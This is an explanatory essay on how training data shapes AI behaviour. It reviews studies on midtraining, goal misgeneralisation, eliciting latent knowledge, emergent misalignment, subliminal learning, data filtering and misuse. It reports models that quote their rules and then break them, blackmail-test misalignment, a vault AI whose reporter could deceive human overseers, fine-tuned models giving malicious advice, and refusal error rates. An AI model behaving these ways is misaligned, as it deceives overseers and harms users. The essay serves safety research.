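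The opposite experiment had a less one-sided result. A model midtrained on the profit rule chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and 164 charter examples reduced this to 46%. The full results show that the model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew, which it chose 38% of the time, although Baines and colleagues describe this as a reversal too.

A company could include contrary examples like these without noticing. For instance, the thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o's training rewarded agreeable answers even though OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged flattery.

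The versions trained with and without the 164 examples differed only when assigning crews. They were about equally accurate about the charter and about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit, so talking to the model would not have revealed the change.

### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers hope midtraining will also cover behaviour they can't demonstrate later. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on assignments that clearly followed the charter but used only five of its seven clauses. The other two appeared only in the midtraining documents.

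The models learned five of the seven clauses almost perfectly, with or without charter documents. On the other two, the documents raised the largest model's score from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The documents helped, but the largest model still followed these two clauses only about half the time, which is too rarely to say it had learned them.

Even this benefit depended partly on examples, because many documents included a worked case. When the researchers replaced those cases with general descriptions of the two clauses, the improvement shrank. In a version of the main experiment with no worked cases for any clause, the documents raised Gemma 3 12B's charter-following from 22% to 37%, instead of to 65%.

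In another experiment they invented a programming language, "Python 4", with eight unusual rules, and demonstrated four of them in fine-tuning. This made the models worse at using the other four. The largest model used those four correctly in about 75% of test problems after midtraining alone, but in 50% after 1,024 fine-tuning examples. The smallest model dropped from 48% to 9%.

The post-training method also mattered. With a 26-billion-parameter model, the researchers replaced fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments with reinforcement learning. When the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised charter-following by only about 8 points, and the model still chose profit in a small majority of cases. When it reasoned first, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

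### Teaching a model its specification

In May 2026, Chloe Li and colleagues proposed a more specific method called model spec midtraining. Anthropic summarises it as training AIs to understand the content of their model spec, a document like the one OpenAI wrote for its models. This understanding then shapes what the AIs learn from later examples.

One of the original demonstrations starts with two copies of a model. One copy learns from documents that connect the model's taste for cream cheese with affordability, and the other learns from documents that connect it with America. Both copies are then fine-tuned on the same examples, which show only that the model likes cream cheese. If the method works, the first copy should favour affordable things in general, and the second should favour American things.

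Baines and colleagues repeated this with six models. They point out that documents praising America could make a model more pro-American without any fine-tuning, so a comparison with an untrained model isn't enough. Let *T* be how often a model shows the trait. The documents change what the model learns from fine-tuning only if

*T*(both) − *T*(fine-tuning only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither) > 0.

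Suppose a model shows a trait 30% of the time with neither the documents nor the fine-tuning, 40% with only the documents, 35% with only the fine-tuning, and 60% with both. The documents alone add 10 percentage points and the fine-tuning alone adds 5, so if the two effects simply added, the model would show the trait 45% of the time with both. The remaining 15 points come from the combination.

This quantity was clearly positive in six of the twelve tests (two per model), barely positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. The models that responded strongly to one value often didn't respond to the other. On this evidence, the effect exists but is small and unreliable.

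The method did much better on a test of blackmail and similar behaviour. Baines and colleagues retrained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and also replaced some of the fine-tuning answers with ones that violated the spec.

| Training | Misalignment with no contrary answers | With 2% contrary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44% | 65% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 6% | 31% |

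The model had a misalignment rate of 67% before any of this training. The spec documents lowered the rate by 38 points with no contrary answers and by 34 points with 2% contrary answers, but at 20% the rate was back to 67%. A newer model, Qwen3, returned to its starting rate only at 80%.

Li and colleagues had reported that the method was more robust than this. But their graph starts at a rate of about 50% with no contrary answers, which left little room for the rate to rise. The rest of their paper gives 5% for the same training, and both Baines and colleagues' replication and a retest of the original models agree with that lower figure.

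Contrary examples weakened the effect of the spec documents less than that of the charter documents. One likely reason is that 98% of the fine-tuning answers in the spec experiment supported the spec, while in the main charter experiment the other 98% of examples supported neither side.

### A replication on Gemini

The most realistic replication is Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), in which researchers adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash. They trained the model on invented forum threads, emails and papers about Gemini's good qualities, then on chats in which it showed those qualities.

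The researchers chose four tests that differed from the training chats. In one, Gemini plays a therapist whose client describes increasingly strange delusions. In another, an AI auditor spends five turns trying to make Gemini abandon one of its traits. Training on the chats improved the results on all four tests. Training on the documents improved the results on most of them, often adding to the gains from the chats, without a significant loss of ability.

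The team spent many weeks on midtraining without a positive result, and early attempts often damaged the model's general abilities. The first documents that worked taught Gemini to list the traits before it reliably showed them in conversation, much like the charter model, which quoted its rules but broke them.

The team also found that individually reasonable examples can together teach a model a bad habit. They had written examples in which the assistant sensibly asks a user to clarify a vague request. After training on them, Gemini asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a related problem, in which fine-tuning on answers that were appropriate in their original context led to unsafe or discriminatory answers, and warns that checking examples one at a time may not be enough.

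### What could explain the different results?

Differences in later training are the best-tested explanation for why the effect of training documents lasts in some experiments and not in others. When Baines and colleagues changed 164 examples in the later training and nothing else, the effect nearly disappeared. In Anthropic's experiment, later training rewarded harmlessness, and the effect lasted.

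OpenAI's case lies between these. Its later training was on mathematics and code, which neither supports nor contradicts stories about good AIs, yet the stories made no consistent difference outside the multiple-choice questions. Unrelated training may be enough to remove an effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers instead. This advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

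The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the 77% and 40% are not a fair comparison of formats. The loss of the advantage is the more useful finding. It isn't conclusive, though, because the effect Tice and colleagues found survived a much longer post-training, which did include some safety examples.

The kind of document probably also matters, but the evidence is indirect. OpenAI used Tice and colleagues' fictional scenarios, while Anthropic used documents that explained a constitution. None of the four studies compared the two kinds using the same later training and tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that explaining the reasons for a behaviour matters more than only demonstrating it, and Baines and colleagues found that descriptions work poorly without examples. These findings are compatible, because Anthropic's best answers dealt with a specific case and explained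 the choice.

OpenAI tested directly how far an effect reaches by giving the same models questions close to the documents and tasks far from them. The effect was weaker on the more distant tasks. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) found a similar pattern after using an AI to predict which fine-tuning examples would cause misalignment and removing them. The resulting models did better on multiple-choice tests in most cases, but it was unclear whether they improved in open-ended conversation.

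The similarity between the training data and the test can't fully explain the results, however. Anthropic's advice data looked much less like the blackmail test than the practice scenarios did, but it worked better. Models seem to generalise further when the text explains the principle behind a behaviour, though this is Anthropic's interpretation and few groups outside the company have tested it.

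In Baines and colleagues' experiments, larger models did not consistently learn more from the charter documents. A 4-billion-parameter model learned nothing from them at any dose, so there does seem to be a minimum size. Above that minimum, 50 million tokens of charter text raised charter-following by 43 points in the 12-billion-parameter model and by 36 in the 27-billion-parameter one. The 164 contrary examples overrode the effect of the charter documents even in the largest model.

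Another study from September 2026 makes size look even less reliable as an explanation. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model useful things from flawed data without teaching it the flaws. They invented a marker for a "quarantine" mode and midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens about AIs that misbehave only in that mode. Then they fine-tuned it on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the marker in the instructions, and tested it without the marker.

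The model trained with the documents gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained without them, and other kinds of misbehaviour fell from 41% to 17%. But the results did not carry over reliably to models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family, which O'Brien and colleagues attribute to sensitivity to the training settings. Instructions that resembled the quarantine instructions could also bring the bad behaviour back. A simpler method, which adds an instruction to give harmful advice during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, reduced the risky advice further and needed no midtraining.

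Differences in training settings could therefore explain part of the disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI, but outsiders can't check because neither company has published its full training process. Researchers could test this explanation directly by training copies of one model on either Anthropic's documents or Tice and colleagues'. They would then put each copy through the same post-training, once with a few contrary examples and once without, and compare the resulting models on long agentic tasks that don't resemble any of the documents.

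## Can training data settle what a model learns to pursue?

In the trading-crew experiment, nearly all the assignments fitted both the charter and the profit rule. A million more of the same kind would not have determined which rule the model learned, because they would also have fitted both. This problem is called underspecification. Several different learned behaviours fit the training data equally well, and they look identical until the model meets a case where they differ. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) brought the problem to wide attention in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

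### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a simple video game. An AI agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

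In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its developers did not intend. In the coin game, the target was right and every reward was correct, unlike OpenAI's thumbs-up signal, which rewarded the wrong thing. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level.

An agent that only runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.1% of levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. That small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava more successfully.

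The agent might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right, so Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest scores to positions just before the wall. Two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same levels.

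The agent became much better at going for the coin when the researchers placed it at random in just 2% of training levels, and it improved further when they did this in more levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

So few examples can matter when the rest of the data doesn't offset them. Suppose an agent that only runs right hits a moved coin half the time. Over 1,000 levels with the coin at the end, it collects 1,000 coins, as many as an agent that looks for coins. If 20 of the levels have moved coins, it collects 990, slightly fewer than the other agent. Both agents score the same on the remaining 980 levels, so those levels don't offset the difference. Likewise, the rest of the training data didn't offset the 164 profit examples.

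Some ambiguities are harder to remove. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in larger and larger regions around the corner. The agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there.

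In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent was then tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data can't show that this was a mistake, because the rewarded colour and shape always appeared together. The researchers would have had to decide which of the two the agent should pursue and add examples that rewarded only that one.

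The CoinRun failure was a data problem by the perfect-data test, because training on levels with the coin in every position would have prevented it. But a developer has to realise that the coin might move before they can add those levels.

### When nobody can label the example that matters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where nobody can supply the distinguishing examples. In this imagined case, an AI runs a vault to protect a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans might fool them by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake.

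To predict the video correctly, the model must have inferred that the tampering will happen. The developers therefore want to train an extra part, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on them: a direct translator, which reports what the model has inferred about the vault, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

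| What happens | Truth: is the diamond there? | What a person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No | No | No |
| A thief tampers clumsily with the camera | No | No | No | No |
| A thief tampers undetectably | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last row, and people can't label that case correctly. If such a case gets into the training data, they will label it "yes", so training will penalize the direct translator for answering honestly. Suppose people label 10,000 cases, and undetectable tampering fools them in 50. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, and the direct translator matches only 9,950. Those 50 cases would teach the reporter the wrong rule, unlike the few unusual examples in CoinRun that taught the agent the right one.

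Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better data. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and then labels what really happened. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates the best possible human observer, who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would still give a false answer if the AI used a trick relying on physics no human understands.

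People could first use AI assistants to learn more about the world. But a model might gain some kinds of knowledge through training much more efficiently than people could through any research they could follow, so the vault's AI could still contain knowledge that neither people nor their assistants had. People could also adopt whatever picture of the world best predicts the videos. In the worst case, nothing in that picture would correspond to a diamond, so they couldn't use it to answer the question.

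Perfect data would favour the direct translator, so in principle this too is a data problem. In practice nobody could produce the labels.

Christiano and colleagues argue from the worst case, rejecting a method if they can describe any consistent world in which it fails, however unlikely that world is. They find it plausible at first that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter, because the model already understands what is happening and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. Their argument therefore shows that labels can't guarantee honesty, which is a much weaker claim than that training will produce a human simulator.

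They conclude that something other than the labels has to favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, describes one proposal in *ELK prize results*. It compares two worlds with identical videos, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which someone has stolen it. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. This would change what training rewards rather than fix the data.

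### What behaviour leaves open about values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people's behaviour alone is not enough to infer what they value. This is a problem for some researchers' hope that an AI system could learn people's values by watching what they do.

They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which gives how much the person values each outcome, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into actions. The planner includes the person's skill, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*), such as someone always choosing cake over fruit.

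| Value of cake | Value of fruit | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the most valued option | Cake |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the least valued option | Cake |
| 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever its value | Cake |

Suppose someone chooses cake over fruit. They might prefer cake and act on that preference, prefer fruit but choose against their preference, or have no preference and choose cake anyway. A helpful assistant should serve cake in the first case, fruit in the second, and either in the third. Watching for longer doesn't help, because even a complete record of what the person would do in every possible situation fits all three explanations. The second always fits because reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. If a planner *p* turns a reward function *R* into behaviour *p*(*R*), define −*p* as the planner that does with any reward function what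 *p* would do with its negative. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*).

Choosing the simplest description doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program. The third description is about as short as any can be, since it only has to reproduce the behaviour. A realistic description must also specify which choices were mistakes, for example by stating how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes it longer. All of these comparisons assume a reasonable programming language.

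People often agree when they judge what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about sensible behaviour that they can't have learned from observation alone, and hope that a few such assumptions would let a system work out the rest from data.

Someone who always takes cake almost certainly likes it, but behavior is often harder to interpret. Someone who scrolls through videos until two in the morning may be enjoying them or failing to stop, and the viewing records fit both explanations. A company that trains its system to increase viewing time assumes that people keep watching because they enjoy the videos.

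### Insecure code and malicious answers

The ambiguity in CoinRun is easy to see once someone points it out. Language models can also learn things that a person reading their training data would not expect.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

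In the original tests, the same insecure code did not have this effect when the users in the training data asked for it for educational purposes. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They leave the training answers unchanged but add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when people use the model.

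In one demonstration, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. The table shows how the model then answered other questions.

| Instruction added during training | Language | Capitals? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Spanish | Yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | English | Often |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Spanish | Almost never |

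Models trained on the same set of answers therefore learned three different behaviours. Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" for the insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this kind of instruction reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. The models still learned to write insecure code.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad code less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the flaws had no protective effect, which supports this explanation.

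The effect of an instruction also depends on what the model has already learned. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob answers in Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob." had not worked before this training, but afterwards it worked about as well as the instruction to speak Spanish. The effect was weaker in a similar test with an assistant called Alice, who used capitals.

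Inoculation prompting is an unusual data fix because it adds an instruction to the training text but leaves every bad answer in place.

### Good examples can hide the problem

Adding good examples to the training data, the more obvious remedy, can leave misalignment that standard questions don't reveal. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the system prompt asked for answers formatted like Python code, 22.3% were misaligned even though only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

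Models trained on insecure code first and on up to 10,000 good conversations afterwards could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code data. Similarly, a system prompt worded like the training instruction could bring back misbehaviour in inoculated models, even if the prompt meant the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) adds that the behaviour returns more strongly the closer the model's internal representation of a prompt is to that of the training instruction.

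All three remedies still reduced misbehaviour overall. But a developer who adds good data and then repeats the usual tests could wrongly conclude that the model no longer misbehaves.

Emergent misalignment is also less widespread than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs, each with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. The same dataset can therefore produce an aligned or a misaligned model, depending on when the developer stops training.

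Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Models had seemed to recover quickly when retrained on good examples, but most of this recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. As of November 2026, researchers still disagreed about why narrow data have such broad effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

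### Preferences that pass through numbers

Insecure code is at least recognizable as bad training data. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, one model passes a trait to another through data that have no visible connection with that trait.

To reproduce this, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, 2026) instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, actor or politician and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw away any output that wasn't a correctly formatted list. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists without showing it the instruction.

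In the most striking case, a student model was trained on lists of numbers from a teacher model that strongly favored Donald Trump. The student named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's lists. Yet a simple statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two kinds of lists (its AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance).

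Meaningful text can also pass a model's traits to another model trained on it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes student models trained on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model with a preference for dolphins. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was about something else, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. A developer who filters synthetic data by reading it could miss this completely. Recording which model wrote the data and testing that model for unwanted traits may work better.

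The effect is real but fragile. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral, one of their three models, and some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. Most evidence comes from teachers and students built on the same model, so numbers that pass on a preference to one student may not do so to a student built on a different model.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that subliminal learning disappeared in their experiments when they trained all of a model's parameters. With LoRA, which uses less computation because it trains only a small add-on to the model, subliminal learning usually appeared only when training and testing used the same system prompt. In one setting, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the training prompt but in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9%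 before training.

Later work shows the effect isn't limited to lists of numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new tasks, along with a method that can detect and prevent it without harming the model's performance. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), traits passed to a model through the scores another model gave its answers. It is unclear how much the effect matters when a company trains a large model in full.

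### How much does the model bring to the data?

Someone could object that the argument from underspecification would also rule out successful generalisation. Any finite dataset is consistent with some strange rules, so if training were equally likely to produce every rule that fits, no model would handle new cases correctly. Models often do, because learning methods favour some rules over others.

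Language models also learn human concepts in pretraining, so a few examples of honest answers may be enough to pick out a concept of honesty that a model already has. Even emergent misalignment is partly predictable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that in all twelve settings tested, models misbehaved less on prompts that were further from the training data in the original model's internal representation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Developers might use such methods to find a bad dataset before training on it.

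Varied data then remove many of the remaining ambiguities, as the moved coins did. The new examples may not need labels. The *CoinRun* study describes an agent that kept training on levels with moved coins, where it received no reward information, and learned to go back for coins it had passed.

This reply is convincing when people can recognise a failure and check the right answer. A developer can see where the coin is, and if the agent runs past it, they can add more levels and train again. Many everyday chatbot failures are like this.

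The argument that training data can settle what a model pursues is weaker where it assumes that the model will learn the intended rule. In CoinRun, an agent learned to run right rather than to reach the coin, and in the maze another learned to follow colour rather than shape. Human concepts don't guarantee a good result either, because pretraining supplies the concept of a malicious assistant as well as an honest one. Tan and colleagues suspect that emergent misalignment arises this way, because the model treats the bad code it is trained on as a sign of malice.

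In the vault example, "what is true" and "what a person would believe" are both familiar concepts that appear often in ordinary text. A model that understands both could learn to report either one. More varied examples would help only if someone could label cases where the two differ.

Developers can test part of this with questions that experts can answer but ordinary labellers often get wrong. If a model trained on the labellers' answers gave the experts' answers instead, that would be good evidence that training favours telling the truth over imitating labellers. But the test covers only mistakes that some expert can catch, and the vault's AI might use a trick that no expert understands.

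## Which harms from chatbots and agents lie beyond their training data?

A language model that has learned exactly the rule its developers intended can still do harm, because the person giving it instructions may be a criminal. One defence is to remove dangerous knowledge from the training text, so that the model is of little use to such a person.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they filtered out text about biology that might help someone make a weapon.

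Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this check and went straight into the training set. A small classifier can then check the rest and restore harmless ones, such as an article on hospital hygiene that mentions pathogens. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents.

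The researchers measured what the models knew with a public test of related but harmless knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on this test, when guessing should score 25%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that didn't show the model the options, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

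Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. The table compares filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material.

| What someone does to the model | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks it directly | Reveals little | Reveals little |
| Fine-tunes it on relevant biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Gives way much sooner |
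| Fine-tunes it on ordinary Wikipedia text | Still reveals little | Soon gives way |
| Gives it a passage containing the answer | Answers well | Resists |
| Fine-tunes it and gives it the passage | Answers well | Answers well |

Circuit breaking hides knowledge the model still has, whereas a filtered model never learned it, which probably explains the second and third rows. The 10,000 steps used 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the need for computing power would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good text would be harder to get than computing power, because the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make.

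The last two rows show that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody supplies, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with that search tool could read the information without a model. This is partly reassuring, although a model might explain a paper that a novice could not follow. They also see a use for this weakness: a company could keep the knowledge out of its model and let only trusted scientists connect the model to a database that contains it. The company could then withdraw access without retraining the model.

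### Skills and tendencies

Filtering training data seems to work less well on behaviour that takes no special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites early evidence that filtering prevents complex harms, such as help with weapons, better than simple ones, such as offensive text.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can find most precise scientific facts because they come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests from almost any text. Other teams that filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to trick, perhaps because a model has to recognize abuse to resist producing it. That explanation would also fit Tice and colleagues' finding that removing text about AI improved a model's choices less than adding examples of well-behaved AIs did.

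Some complex skills cannot be filtered out of training data without losing useful abilities. Bengio and colleagues give the example of programming, which honest customers value but which also helps people break into computers. A filter that removed everything a hacker could use would also remove much of what a programmer needs.

### The same email for business and fraud

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that in most cases of misuse, the harm depends on context the model doesn't have. For example, an email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and that they need to open an attachment. If the attachment is a project plan, this is ordinary office work, but if it contains malicious software, the email is phishing. A model asked to write the email has no access to the attachment or the sender's intentions.

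Suppose people ask a model to write a million business emails, and 1,000 of the requests come from fraudsters who word them exactly as everyone else does. The model can write them all and help 1,000 fraudsters, or refuse them all and turn away 999,000 honest people. This error is irreducible because the model's input doesn't include the sender's purpose. Training on another million phishing emails would not help, since they look like business emails too.

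Their other examples work the same way. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask general questions about biology. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous links can block phishing emails whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. A company can also review an account after hundreds of requests, which reveal far more about the user's purpose than a single request does.

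They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should always refuse to make them. They had also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but removed that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether someone consented. Many developers therefore have their models refuse all nudity, which inconveniences honest users much less than refusing all email would.

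One of their supporting points has weakened since 2024. They wrote that information on making pathogens was readily available online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Bengio and colleagues report that by November 2025, three leading developers had added stronger protections because they could not rule out through testing that new models would help people make biological weapons.

### Can a model learn to recognise bad intentions?

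A reader commenting on the essay points out a tension in how companies present their products. If a model is as intelligent as a person, it is hard to see why it could not work out what someone is using it for. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that developers have to judge which is better for each risk.

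The reply is strongest where the model has more context. An agent that builds a fake bank website, collects addresses and sends the emails carries out every step of the fraud, so developers can train it to recognise the pattern and stop. But a careful fraudster could give each step to a different model or start a new conversation for each one.

A model that judges context well will still refuse many honest requests when misuse is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are fraudulent, and the model recognises 90% of them and wrongly refuses 1% of the others. It refuses 900 fraudulent requests and 9,990 honest ones, so about 92% of its refusals are mistakes. Better training could improve both rates, but only as far as the available context allows.

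Attackers can also try more than once. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time in ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is roughly 0.5, and at least one of a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed. A company could prevent many of these attacks without changing the model by suspending accounts after several suspicious failures, though attackers can open new accounts.

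So training a model to refuse reduces misuse, and safety can sometimes be a property of a model. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim otherwise. They say that training and testing models is useful, and that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias than to misuse.

### A companion for teenagers

Engineers usually assess a product's safety in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety and contrasts it with upstream work on frontier models, which covers abilities and behaviour not tied to one application.

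Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbot characters. State attorneys general told a bankruptcy court that the company had invited millions of people, including children, to use characters "designed to mimic human conversation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They also said the company had marketed the service as harmless entertainment while knowing that the chatbots posed serious risks. Several families have sued, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

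These are allegations, and a suicide can have many causes. But we can still ask what each remedy could have changed if the families are right.

Better training data could have made the most dangerous conversations safer. Developers could have added examples in which a character drops its role when a user mentions suicide and directs the user to help. They could also have filtered out romantic role-play. Neither change would solve the problem of a lonely 14-year-old who spends hours every night with a character and stops seeing friends. More natural dialogue in the training data might make this worse, because users become attached more easily to a more convincing character. Training that rewards responses users approve of would also make the character sycophantic.

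A different product could have had age checks, time limits and characters that don't present themselves as partners or doctors. In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. This change restricted who could use the product and for what, and the company could have made it without changing the model.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, for reasons that went beyond the lawsuits against it. In court the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million and emphasises development costs.

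Character.AI's bankruptcy also raised the question of what would happen to years of intimate conversations. In early December, Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Users' chat histories will move to the new owner, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not. Character.AI says that this is not a sale to a data buyer. A court was due to consider the deal on December 7 and 8. The privacy risk comes from keeping the conversations, so no change to the model's training data would remove it, whatever the court decides.

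Closing a companion service can also hurt users whom the company encouraged to form attachments. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify about 575,000 Reddit posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, as being about harm from AI. Grief over discontinued companions was one of the growing complaints. The figures are rough because only 70% of a sample of the selected posts concerned such harm, and Reddit users are younger and more often male than the general public.

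### Wrong answers about voting

Better training data seems more likely to help with voting questions, because they usually have a correct answer that anyone can look up. Narayanan and Kapoor treat wrong answers about elections as a case where studying the model makes sense.

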